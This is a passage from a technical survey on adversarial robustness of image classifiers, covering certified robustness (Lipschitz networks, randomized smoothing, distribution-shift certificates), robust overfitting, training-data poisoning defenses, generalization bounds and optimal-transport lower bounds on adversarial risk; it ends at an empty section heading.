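- An average-loss certificate, such as "the expected loss is at most 0.2 for every distribution in the ambiguity set", limits the total damage but not where it falls. Sinha and colleagues' certificate is of this kind.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at the stated radius. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack.

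Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey of certified networks, that a per-image certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer is stable but not necessarily correct. If the classifier mislabels a photograph, the certificate guarantees only that all nearby images get the same wrong label. They also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network can be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it, while a linear classifier is easy to certify but may have very small certified radii.

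### From average loss to errors

An average-loss certificate also limits the error rate. If a classifier mislabels an image, some wrong class has at least as high a probability as the right one, so the right one has at most 1/2. The cross-entropy loss on that image is then at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If the expected loss is at most B for every distribution in the ambiguity set, then for each of them

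error rate ≤ B / ln 2.

With B = 0.2, the error rate can't exceed 29%. With B above 0.693, the certificate gives no information about errors at all.

This bound on the average loss does not guarantee that any particular image is classified correctly. In a test set of 10,000 images, an average loss of 0.2 means a total loss of 2,000, and any one image could account for enough of that total to be misclassified. To guarantee that every image is classified correctly, the average would have to be below 0.693/10,000, or about 0.00007.

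Per-image certificates limit the average error. If 60% of the test images are classified correctly and certified at radius ε, the error is at most 40% under every distribution in the W∞ ball of radius ε around the test sample. Certificates also give a proved upper bound on the error against an attacker with an average budget. The bound comes from replacing the distances to the decision boundary in the earlier four-image calculation with certified radii, and it holds because changing an image's classification takes a move at least as long as its certified radius.

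### Checking one image exactly

The most direct way to certify an image is to search the whole ball around it. In a ReLU network, each unit is either off (with output 0) or on. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear, and a linear program can determine whether another class can get the highest score. But if 40 units could be either on or off within the ball, there are up to 2⁴⁰ combinations to check, or about a trillion.

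Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but exact verification is still NP-hard. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that nobody had scaled it beyond networks with about 100,000 units. Even those networks needed training that limited what they could learn.

Faster verifiers replace the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger, simpler set. If no point in the larger set changes the label, the image is safe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs that change the label. Brau and colleagues consider even these methods too slow for real-time use.

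### Bounding the slope of the loss

A much cheaper approach uses a single number for the whole network. The loss is Lipschitz with constant L if moving an image by a distance d never changes its loss by more than L·d. For any Q in the W₁ ball of radius ε around P, take the cheapest coupling that keeps labels fixed. Then

E_Q[ℓ(θ; x′, y)] − E_P[ℓ(θ; x, y)] = E[ℓ(θ; x′, y) − ℓ(θ; x, y)] ≤ L·E‖x′ − x‖ ≤ L·ε.

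The worst expected loss is therefore at most the ordinary expected loss plus Lε. The bound also holds for the smaller W₂ and W∞ balls of the same radius.

Suppose the ordinary loss is 0.1 and ε = 0.1. If L = 1, the worst loss is at most 0.2, and the error rate is at most 29%. If L = 100, the bound on the worst loss is 10.1, which is too large to limit the error rate.

Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a simple bound on L, but it is usually far too large. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the product is about a million. The true constant may be much smaller, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most.

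Even the exact Lipschitz constant can give a loose bound, because the loss may be steep only where the attacker has no reason to go. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), whose two-stage attack was described earlier, give an example in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* with a single data point at x = 2. The loss is |x| for |x| ≤ 1 and |x|/2 + 1/2 elsewhere. Its steepest slope is 1, so the Lipschitz bound on the worst loss is 1.5 + ε. But the steep part lies between −1 and 1, where the loss is lower than at the starting point. The attacker does best by moving right, where the slope is 1/2, so the true worst loss is 1.5 + ε/2.

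### When the bound is exact

Le and colleagues worked out how close the Lipschitz bound comes for ReLU networks. Each pattern D of units that are on gives one linear region, where a matrix J_D describes how the outputs change with the image. For an ℓ2 budget, they take

L = √2 · max over D of ‖J_D‖,

where ‖J_D‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. The factor √2 comes from the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the network's outputs is never longer than √2.

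They also define a smaller number, λ. It is the fastest rate at which a wrong class can gain on the right one along a straight path that stays in one region forever. They prove that

mean loss + λε ≤ worst loss over the W₁ ball ≤ mean loss + Lε.

The lower bound comes from an attack on a single image, which has probability 1/n. The attacker moves a tiny share s of that probability a huge distance d along the path, with s·d/n = ε. The loss at the destination is about λd, so the expected loss rises by about (s/n)·λd = λε.

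The two bounds are equal if the steepest region extends forever in its steepest direction, and if moving that way raises one wrong output exactly as fast as it lowers the right one. A linear classifier with outputs w·x/2 and −w·x/2 has only one region and meets both conditions, so its worst loss is exactly the mean loss plus ε times the length of w. Le and colleagues also show that the bounds are equal for one network with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden units. Eight units have at most 256 on–off patterns, but 1,000 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and they acknowledge that checking them all is impractical.

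A more basic problem is that the lower bound may not hold for images. The attack behind it moves probability arbitrarily far, but pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so no two CIFAR-10 images are more than √3072, or about 55, apart. When the bounds meet, they are exact only for an attacker who may use pixel values outside this range. The upper bound still holds with the pixel limits, but it may be much too high.

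Le and colleagues state a similar pair of bounds for networks with smooth units, using the steepest slope at any single point. The upper bound is correct, but the lower bound is false in general. A network with one input x and two outputs, tanh x and 0, is a counterexample. The steepest slope of the difference between the outputs is 1, so the lower bound would be the mean loss plus ε. But tanh x stays between −1 and 1, so the loss can never exceed ln(1 + e), about 1.31, and the bound fails for every ε above that. The proof reuses the long straight path from the ReLU case, but the slope of a smooth network can change along that path.

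The upper bound is also weak for transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information between them using attention layers. Le and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that the constant of an attention layer grows at most like √n with input length n. Multiplying over H layers gives a bound that grows like n^(H/2). With 196 patches and 12 layers, that factor alone is about 6 × 10¹³. The true constant may be far smaller, but nobody has a way to prove it. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design that processes small areas of an image.

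### Networks built to be certified

Instead of measuring L after training, one can build a network with a known, small L. This also gives a certificate for each image. Suppose that moving an image by d moves the network's list of outputs by at most L·d in Euclidean length. The difference between any two outputs then changes by at most √2·L·d. If the highest output leads the second highest by a margin m, no perturbation shorter than

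m / (√2·L)

can change the label. With L = 1 and outputs of 0.9 and 0.5 for the top two classes, the certified radius is 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. Computing it takes a single run of the network.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless L is small. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, but that margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

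Designers often keep L at 1 by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A chain of such layers can't stretch any distance, and this bound is much tighter than the product for ordinary layers. Training must then produce large margins, so the loss usually penalises images whose margin is too small for the target radius, even if the network labels them correctly.

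Orthogonal layers used to take so much computation to train that certified networks stayed small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) adjust the orthogonal matrices directly, with small rotations at each training step. They also replace convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts of some of the features by one position. These changes let them train networks with up to two billion parameters.

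### Certifying with noise

Randomised smoothing gives per-image certificates for any classifier, without knowing anything about its Lipschitz constant. It does this by replacing the classifier with a new one. Given a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g works as follows:

1. Add random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image x.
2. Record which class f gives the noisy image.
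3. Return the class that f would give most often over all possible noise.

Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under the noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every image within Euclidean distance

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

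The proof asks which base classifier would make g easiest to fool. With two classes, all we know about f is that it answers A with probability p_A when the noise is centred on x. If the attacker moves the centre by δ, the probability of A falls most when f is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. In that case it becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the probability of A from 90% to 61% at worst, so A is still the most likely class. The worst-case probability falls to 50% at a length of 0.64. The formula can't be improved without knowing more about f, because f might be this linear classifier.

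Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate for each image. This took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, where they certified only 500 images. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at that speed would take about 64 days on one of their processors. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label.

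More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the best choice of σ for each radius gave these results:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The certificate applies to g, which is slower than f. In everyday use, g can predict from 100 noisy copies of an image in 0.15 seconds, and it abstains if the vote is too close. An attacker can make g abstain often by moving images to where the classes are almost tied, although the perturbation may stay inside the certified radius and never produce a wrong label.

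### Accuracy under a shifted distribution

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) extended smoothing from single images to whole distributions. Its classifier adds noise to each image only once and returns the label f gives, without a vote. Let h(x, y) be the probability that this label is correct.

Two clouds of normal noise whose centres are a distance d apart overlap heavily when d is small compared with σ. The probability of any event differs between them by at most

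ψ(d) = erf(d / (2√2·σ)),

where erf is the error function, so h also differs by at most ψ(d) between the two images. Now take any distribution Q in the W₁ ball of radius ε and the cheapest coupling of P and Q. The accuracy under Q differs from that under P by at most the average of ψ(d) over the coupling. Since ψ rises ever more slowly as d grows, the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average distance. The accuracy therefore falls by at most ψ(ε).

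With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the largest possible drop is 19.7 percentage points, so a classifier with 70% accuracy under noise keeps at least 50.3% under any such shift. For small ε, the drop is at most about 0.4·ε/σ. This bound has the same form as the Lipschitz bound, but its constant depends only on the noise, so it holds for any network, including a transformer.

Like the average-loss certificate, this one covers overall accuracy but not individual predictions. It takes much less computation than certifying images one by one. Kumar and colleagues certified the entire CIFAR-10 distribution in about 25 seconds, using 100,000 noisy samples.

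For changes in colour balance, which can alter every pixel a lot, the noise can be random colour changes instead of pixel noise, with distance measured by the size of the colour change. In one version, the classifier kept just one randomly chosen colour channel of each image. Its certified accuracy was 87.1% however large the colour shift, presumably because rescaling a channel makes no difference once its brightness is normalised.

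### How far proofs lag behind attacks

The best Lipschitz networks of 2025 and 2026 still have much lower certified accuracy than adversarially trained networks have under attack. The table compares them on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 budgets. Hu and colleagues report the certified figures for LipNeXt and for BRONet, a 2025 network that also uses orthogonal layers. Both were trained on extra generated images. The last row shows the accuracy that Le and colleagues measured with AutoAttack for an adversarially trained network from 2023.

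| Network | Evidence | No attack | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | Proof | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% | – |
| LipNeXt | Proof | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| Adversarial training | AutoAttack | 95.5% | – | – | – | 85.0% |

The adversarially trained network scores 29 points higher at a radius of 0.5 than LipNeXt does at 0.42. Not all of this gap can be attributed to looseness in the proofs, because the networks are different and keeping L at 1 restricts what a network can learn. AutoAttack may also miss some adversarial examples.

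None of these certificates guarantees much robustness at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A perturbation within that budget can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, but a certified radius of 0.42 covers every ℓ∞ attack only for budgets just under 2/255 or smaller.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 0.14. At a radius of 1, a version trained for that radius reached 22.4%, with 41.0% accuracy on clean images. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier had already reached 37% at the same radius in 2019, with 57% on clean images. Smoothing is therefore more accurate at large radii, but each certificate takes 100,000 runs of the network instead of one and has a small chance of being wrong.

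Certificates that are valid in theory can also fail in software. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the original program for a well-known type of certified network. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, even though many adversarial examples existed within that radius. A common method for estimating how much a layer stretches vectors approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radii too large. Brau and colleagues also note that LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so the proof that L = 1 depends on rounding errors staying small throughout the calculation.

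### Tampered training data

The W∞ ball can also protect against an attacker who perturbs the training images instead of the test images. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studies attackers who move each training image by at most ε and keep its correct label. Checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack, but a network trained on these images may do badly on clean ones.

Let P be the clean distribution and P̂ the perturbed one. Tao and colleagues proved that for every classifier,

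ordinary risk on P ≤ adversarial risk on P̂ with budget ε.

The proof uses the attack's coupling of P and P̂, which moves no probability farther than ε. Reversing the coupling moves P̂ back to P over the same distances, so P lies in the W∞ ball of radius ε around P̂. The expected loss on P is then at most the largest expected loss over that ball, which equals the adversarial risk on P̂.

For example, suppose the points 0 and 1 are labelled "minus", the point 4 is labelled "plus", and an attacker with a budget of 1 moves 1 to 2 and 4 to 5. A threshold of 4.5 classifies the tampered points 0, 2 and 5 correctly but misclassifies the clean point 4. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 has to allow for 2 moving to 3 and 5 moving to 4, so its threshold must be at least 3 and less than 4. Every such threshold classifies the clean points correctly.

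Tao and colleagues also analysed a model in which one strong feature has mean y, where y is the label (+1 or −1), and d weak features have mean 0.01·y. Every feature has normal noise with standard deviation 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can change each weak feature's mean to −0.01·y. With d = 10,000, the best classifier for the clean data is right 92% of the time. The best classifier for the tampered data gives the weak features weights of the wrong sign, and is right only half the time on clean data. The best robust linear classifier for the tampered data gives the weak features zero weight and is right 84% of the time. In experiments with six attacks on real images, adversarial training also recovered much of the lost accuracy.

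The guarantee requires the defender's budget to be at least as large as the attacker's, which the defender may not know. If the defender's budget is too small, P may lie outside the ball, and if it is much too large, the bound becomes loose. The theorem also assumes that the training data behave like draws from a fixed distribution. It doesn't cover attackers who exploit the order in which a network sees the images, or who change labels.

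The theorem uses the true adversarial risk on the tampered data, but PGD gives only a lower estimate of it. A defender who wants a proof can add Lε to the ordinary loss on the tampered data, using the Lipschitz bound, or subtract ψ(ε) from the accuracy on tampered images held out from training, using the smoothing bound of Kumar and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues tested the smoothing bound on CIFAR-10 images perturbed to make them useless for training. The noisy classifier was about as accurate on clean images as on tampered ones, even when the perturbations were large, but the noise made it substantially less accurate overall.

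## Does robustness on the training sample extend to new data?

Let P be the distribution that new images come from, and let P_n be the training sample, which gives probability 1/n to each of n images. Robustness on the sample would guarantee accuracy on new data if P were inside the ball around P_n that the defender prepares for, but for photographs P is far outside it.

Every distribution in the W∞ ball around P_n puts all its probability within ε of some training image. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, only near-copies of training images are that close, and a new photograph is almost never one, so the ball does not contain the population distribution. Differences in label frequency also exclude it. If 10% of all images show dogs but 10.2% of training images do, no coupling that keeps labels fixed can turn one distribution into the other, so the W∞ distance between them is infinite.

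### How slowly a sample approaches its population

If we count a label change as a distance of 1 and measure the average distance, W₁, the sample does approach P, but slowly. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) uses the standard rates for data in d dimensions, where the expected distance shrinks like n^(−1/2) when d is 1 and like n^(−1/d) when d is 3 or more. The rate slows in higher dimensions because the sample has to fill the space. To have a sample point in every cell of side 0.1, we need 10 points on a line of length 1, 100 in a unit square and 10^d in a unit cube of d dimensions.

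CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values per image and 50,000 training images, so n^(−1/d) is 0.996. Halving the distance would take 2^3072 (about 10^925) times as many images.

This calculation is too pessimistic if the images occupy only a small part of the space. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, cites evidence that real data lie near a low-dimensional surface, and Salvatore and colleagues estimated 10 or 20 dimensions for photographs of one class. Kim and Kwon give a second rate that depends on this smaller dimension. With 20 dimensions, n^(−1/20) is 0.58, and halving the distance takes about a million times as many images. With 10 dimensions, it takes about a thousand times as many. Making the ball large enough to contain P is therefore impractical. A ball that large would probably also let the attacker change images of cats into images of dogs.

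### Bounds that depend on the classifier

It is enough for the defender that the classifier's adversarial risk on the sample is close to its adversarial risk on P, whether or not P is inside the ball.

If a classifier is chosen without looking at the sample, its robustness on the sample extends to new data, up to sampling error. Each image either has an adversarial example within the budget or doesn't, so the adversarial risk is the proportion of images that do, and the number of pixels doesn't affect how accurately a sample estimates it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, the proportion among 10,000 test images is within 1.4 percentage points of the true proportion with 95% probability.

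Training images are less trustworthy, because training looks for a classifier that does well on exactly those images. If it chooses among N classifiers, then with probability 1 − δ the gap between sample and population is at most

√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

for all of them at once. For a million classifiers, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, that is only 1.3 points. But a network with k parameters of 32 bits each can be any of 2^(32k) classifiers, and the bound then stays below 100% only if k is less than about 4,500. For parameters that vary continuously, theorists replace N with a covering number, which is the number of classifiers needed to come close to every classifier in the class.

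The certificate of Sinha and colleagues has an extra term of this kind when it covers new data. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), for all θ, ρ and γ at once, the worst expected loss within a transport cost of ρ from P is at most the earlier bound computed on the sample, γρ + E_P_n[φ_γ(θ; x, y)], plus a sampling error ε_n(t). For a network with k parameters,

ε_n(t) = b₁·√(kA/n) + b₂·A·√(t/n).

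Here b₁ and b₂ are constants, and A grows with the range of the parameters and with how sensitive the loss is to them. Even if b₁ and A were both 1, the first term would be about 4.1 for a network with a million parameters trained on the 60,000 MNIST images, far above the 0.693 at which a certificate stops limiting the error rate.

Sinha and colleagues warn that these bounds "may be too large" for security-critical use, and they leave the term out of their plots of the certificate. They suggest computing the certificate on test images instead. If the network and γ are fixed before anyone looks at those images, Hoeffding's inequality also extends the certificate to new data, with a sampling error that doesn't depend on k. With 10,000 test images and a loss that never exceeds 10, this error is about 0.12 at 95% confidence. Test images can therefore show that a network is robust on new data,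 but not when training will produce one.

### A case where robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a sample can be large enough to learn an accurate classifier but too small to learn a robust one. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the image is

x = y·θ\* + noise.

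The vector θ\* has length √d, so its entries have typical size 1. The noise is normal and independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation σ at most a constant times d^(1/4).

For example, let d = 10,000 and σ = 6, and let every entry of θ\* be +1 or −1. From a single labelled image, a learner can build a linear classifier with weights w = y·x. On new images, the score for the correct label averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the error is 0.3%. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average absolute value is 4.9, compared with 1 for θ\*. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 12,100, which raises the error to 72%.

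A robust classifier exists here. With θ\* as the weights, the same attack lowers the score only from 10,000 to 7,500, and the standard deviation is 600. One image isn't enough to find a robust classifier, but averaging y·x over five images removes enough noise to bring the error under attack below 1%.

In general, Schmidt and colleagues showed that averaging works when the number of images is proportional to ε²√d, as long as ε is neither very small nor above 1/4. They also proved that no method can do much better. If the sample is smaller than a constant times ε²√d/log d, the expected error under attack is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, almost as bad as giving every image the same label. The proof uses only one perturbation per class, so the result holds even if the ambiguity set contains only shifted copies of each class, a far smaller set than the W∞ ball.

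The extra data isn't always necessary. In a second model, every value is +1 or −1, like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more images to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes every perturbation smaller than 1, and can then learn from a single image. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had learned similar thresholds.

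Real photographs follow neither model, so Schmidt and colleagues also looked for the effect in experiments. On MNIST, adversarially trained networks reached about 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, a network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalize was specific to robustness.

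### Robust overfitting

Longer training can make this gap worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks with PGD and measured their error on attacked test images throughout training. On CIFAR-10 they reduced the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the data. The test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction and then rose to 51.4%, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Ordinary training rarely behaves like this, and practitioners usually train for as long as they can. The same thing happened on other datasets:

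| Dataset | Budget | Lowest test error under PGD | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop early. With early stopping, PGD training matched the 43.4% error reported for TRADES, which also came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error reached 50.6%. Much of the apparent progress since PGD training had therefore come from choosing when to stop. Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoint using the test images, which makes the low figures slightly too favourable. But by the formula for N classifiers, choosing among a few hundred checkpoints can hardly account for more than two points, so most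 of the eight-point rise on CIFAR-10 is real.

Neither changing the network's size nor using a smoother learning-rate schedule removed the overfitting. Penalties on large weights and augmentation methods such as blending pairs of images reduced it somewhat, but none beat early stopping.

### A distribution that becomes harder to learn

Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, tested whether the changing distributions that PGD produces become harder to learn as training goes on. At selected checkpoints they did the following:

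1. Freeze the current network, and use PGD against it to perturb both the training and the test images.
2. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed training images, with no further attacks.
3. Measure its error on the perturbed test images.

Between the 80th and 120th checkpoints on CIFAR-10, the new network's error rose from 3.6% to 23.89%. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 19% to 48.99%. The rise coincided with the start of robust overfitting. On MNIST, where no robust overfitting occurred, the error stayed low. When Tian and Mao changed the penalty on large weights, the overfitting and the new network's error rose or fell together.

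So a network that never faces a changing attacker also has trouble with the later distributions, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the perturbed data, not just from how adversarial training updates the parameters. This is still a correlation, and overfitting could itself make the network's boundary more irregular, which would then produce perturbations that are harder to learn from.

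Tian and Mao's explanation is that PGD starts to send nearby images in different directions. They take an image x, add two independent random perturbations ρ and ρ′ from the ball, run PGD from both points, and measure the local dispersion

E‖T(x + ρ) − T(x + ρ′)‖²,

where T(x + ρ) is the endpoint of PGD within the ball around x. If the dispersion is large, a training image and a very similar test image can end up far apart. During training the dispersion grew, even though the perturbations became shorter.

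They also prove a bound on the gap between training and test loss that increases with the dispersion. But the theorem applies to a loss function fixed in advance, whereas a trained network depends on the sample. For a fixed function, Hoeffding's inequality already gives a bound of the same order in n that doesn't depend on dispersion. The measurements therefore support their explanation better than the theorem does.

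### More images, real or generated

If the sample is too small, more data is the obvious remedy. Of the methods Rice and colleagues tried, only adding unlabelled photographs could beat early stopping, and only at some checkpoints, because the test error fluctuated a lot. Later networks on RobustBench improved much more, first with extra photographs and then with hundreds of millions of generated images.

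The benefit of generated images is harder to explain. If the generator learned only from the original training images, it can't add information about the world that those images lack. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every procedure that turns n images into a classifier, including one that trains a generator first. The success of generated images therefore suggests that adversarial training on the 50,000 originals was using them inefficiently. With a huge supply of varied images, a network can no longer lower its training loss by memorising each one. But it then learns the generator's distribution, and more samples from the same generator can't correct the differences between that distribution and P.

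### Limit theorems for unrestricted classifiers

Kim and Kwon's main results describe how the adversarial risk on a sample fluctuates. Their classifier can be any measurable function from images to class probabilities, and its loss is one minus the probability it assigns to the right label. The attacker is penalized for the distance it moves each image. Let R(P) be the lowest risk any such classifier can achieve against this attacker.

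The transport cost must be strictly convex and grow faster than the distance, for example the squared distance divided by ε². This excludes the usual per-image budget, which allows any move up to ε and none beyond it. Kim and Kwon show why with three equally common classes at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The attacker may move each point by up to 1, measured as the horizontal plus the vertical distance. The attacker can move all three to (0, 0), where no classifier can do better than guess, so the lowest risk is 2/3. If the third point is even slightly farther to the left, the attacker can merge only the other two, and the lowest risk drops to 1/3. A sample very close to P can therefore have a very different risk.

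For the costs they allow, and if the solution of the dual problem is unique, their first central limit theorem says that

√n·(R(P_n) − E[R(P_n)])

approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. Its variance is the variance, from image to image, of the attacker's payoff against the best classifier. This payoff lies between 0 and 1, so for a large sample of 10,000 images, R(P_n) has a standard deviation of at most about 0.005.

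However, the theorem describes how R(P_n) fluctuates around its own average, and that average is lower than R(P) because the best classifier for a sample can fit chance features of that sample. If sampled images with different labels are all far apart, R(P_n) is close to zero whatever P is. The fluctuations may then be tiny even though R(P_n) is not close to R(P).

The second theorem removes this bias by adding random noise to the images. The difference between the risk on the noisy sample and the risk on the noisy population again shrinks like 1/√n. But the result is about noisy images, and it doesn't establish how large n must be for the normal approximation to be accurate. Both theorems also require uniqueness, which Kim and Kwon prove only for two classes, under conditions that cover classes with densities and connected supports.

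They also bound how much worse the best classifier for the sample is than the best classifier for P. The bound is a multiple of the W₁ distance between P_n and P, so it shrinks at the same slow rate. For 50,000 images, the bound is more than 800 even if the data have only 20 dimensions, although the risk can't exceed 1.

None of this predicts the robust accuracy of a neural network, because a network of fixed size can't represent every measurable function, and training may not find the best one it can represent. Kim and Kwon leave networks and losses such as cross-entropy to future work.

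### Guarantees for a limited class

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, limit the set of classifiers instead. They require a loss between 0 and some maximum B that changes at a limited rate as the image changes. Suppose training finds the parameters with the lowest worst-case loss on the sample. With probability at least 1 − exp(−s²n/(2B²)), the worst-case loss of those parameters on new data is less than 4D_n + s above the best possible in the class. For the usual per-image budget and k parameters confined to a ball of radius 1,

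D_n ≤ 24·√(2·L·B·k/n),

where L limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters.

The theorem also covers softened budgets like those of Bui and colleagues, and its error term doesn't grow as the ambiguity set shrinks, unlike a term in an earlier bound. But the bound is far too loose for neural networks. If L and B are both 1, 4D_n falls below 1 only with more than 18,432 images per parameter, so the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would be enough for only two parameters.

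Their second set of results concerns an attacker who can both reweight images and move them. An OT-regularised divergence measures the total cost of doing so:

D(Q‖P) = inf over η of [ D_f(η‖P) + C(η, Q) ].

The attacker first changes how common each image is, which turns P into η, and then moves the images, which turns η into Q. An f-divergence penalizes the first step, and a transport cost C penalizes the second. With the points 0, 1 and 4, a threshold of 1.2 and no penalty for moves of up to 0.5, moving the points alone gives an error of 1/3. If the attacker first raises the probability of the point at 1 from 1/3 to 1/2, a change with a KL divergence of 0.059, the error becomes 1/2. Birrell and Shen cite earlier experiments in which training against this combined attacker improved robustness.

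They give the first sampling guarantees for this attacker, with an error that shrinks like √(log n/n) in their main examples. The guarantees require a finite transport cost between any two images with the same label, so they cover softened budgets but not strict ones. Reweighting also increases the constants. With the KL divergence, one of the main constants is multiplied by e^M/p₀, where M is the largest transport cost between images with the same label and p₀ is a number below the share of the rarest class. For M = 3 and p₀ = 0.05, this factor is about 400.

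These theorems can apply to neural networks, including ReLU networks with bounded parameters. For a fixed network, they show that the gap between sample and population vanishes as the sample grows. They assume that training comes close to the lowest worst-case loss on the sample, but we can't confirm this with PGD.

They also don't explain robust overfitting, since Birrell and Shen's bound for a per-image budget is no larger than the same kind of bound for training without an attacker. This doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues, because both bounds are upper limits and can be loose. In the Gaussian model, a linear classifier has d weights, so a bound proportional to √(k/n) is small only with at least d images, with or without an attacker, even though ordinary learning needs one image and robust learning needs a number proportional to √d.

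## How well could the best possible classifier do?

A large enough budget makes some errors unavoidable, as in the earlier example of the points 0, 1 and 4 with a budget of 2. Optimal transport gives the lowest error any classifier can reach, including classifiers that no neural network could represent.

### Matching images across two classes

Suppose "minus" and "plus" images are equally common and have distributions P₋ and P₊. If a minus image x and a plus image z lie within 2ε of each other, their midpoint, (x + z)/2, is within ε of both, so the attacker can move both images there. The classifier then receives the same input in both cases and must get one of them wrong.

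The attacker wants to match as many images as possible in this way. A coupling of P₋ and P₊ pairs every bit of probability in one class with a bit in the other. Let

D = min over couplings of Pr(‖x − z‖ > 2ε)

be the smallest share of each class that has to go without a close enough partner. The attacker moves the other 1 − D of each class to midpoints, where the classifier is wrong half the time. The adversarial risk of every classifier is therefore at least (1 − D)/2.

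For example, let the minus images be at 0 and 3, the plus images at 2 and 5, and ε = 1. The attacker can match 0 with 2 and 3 with 5, then move the first pair to 1 and the second to 4. This gives D = 0, so no classifier can do better than guessing, although the original points are easy to classify perfectly. If the attacker instead matches the closest pair, 2 and 3, then 0 and 5 are too far apart to match.

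Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that some classifier reaches this bound, so the lowest possible adversarial risk is exactly (1 − D)/2. The quickest way to see this uses Strassen's theorem, a duality result that Pydi and Jog also rely on:

D = sup over regions A of [ P₊(A) − P₋(A^2ε) ],

where A^2ε contains all points within 2ε of A. Take a region A that comes close to the supremum, and let the classifier answer "plus" within ε of A and "minus" everywhere else. The attacker can't change the answer for a plus image in A, because the whole ball around it gets the answer "plus". A minus image is vulnerable only if it lies within 2ε of A. The error under attack is therefore at most

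½(1 − P₊(A)) + ½P₋(A^2ε),

which is as close to (1 − D)/2 as we like.

Pydi and Jog extended the formula to classes of unequal size. The lowest error is the largest amount of probability that the attacker can match across the classes. In the example with points at 0, 1 and 4 and a budget of 2, the attacker can match all of the plus point's probability of 1/3, so the lowest error is 1/3, as found earlier.

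### Two Gaussian classes

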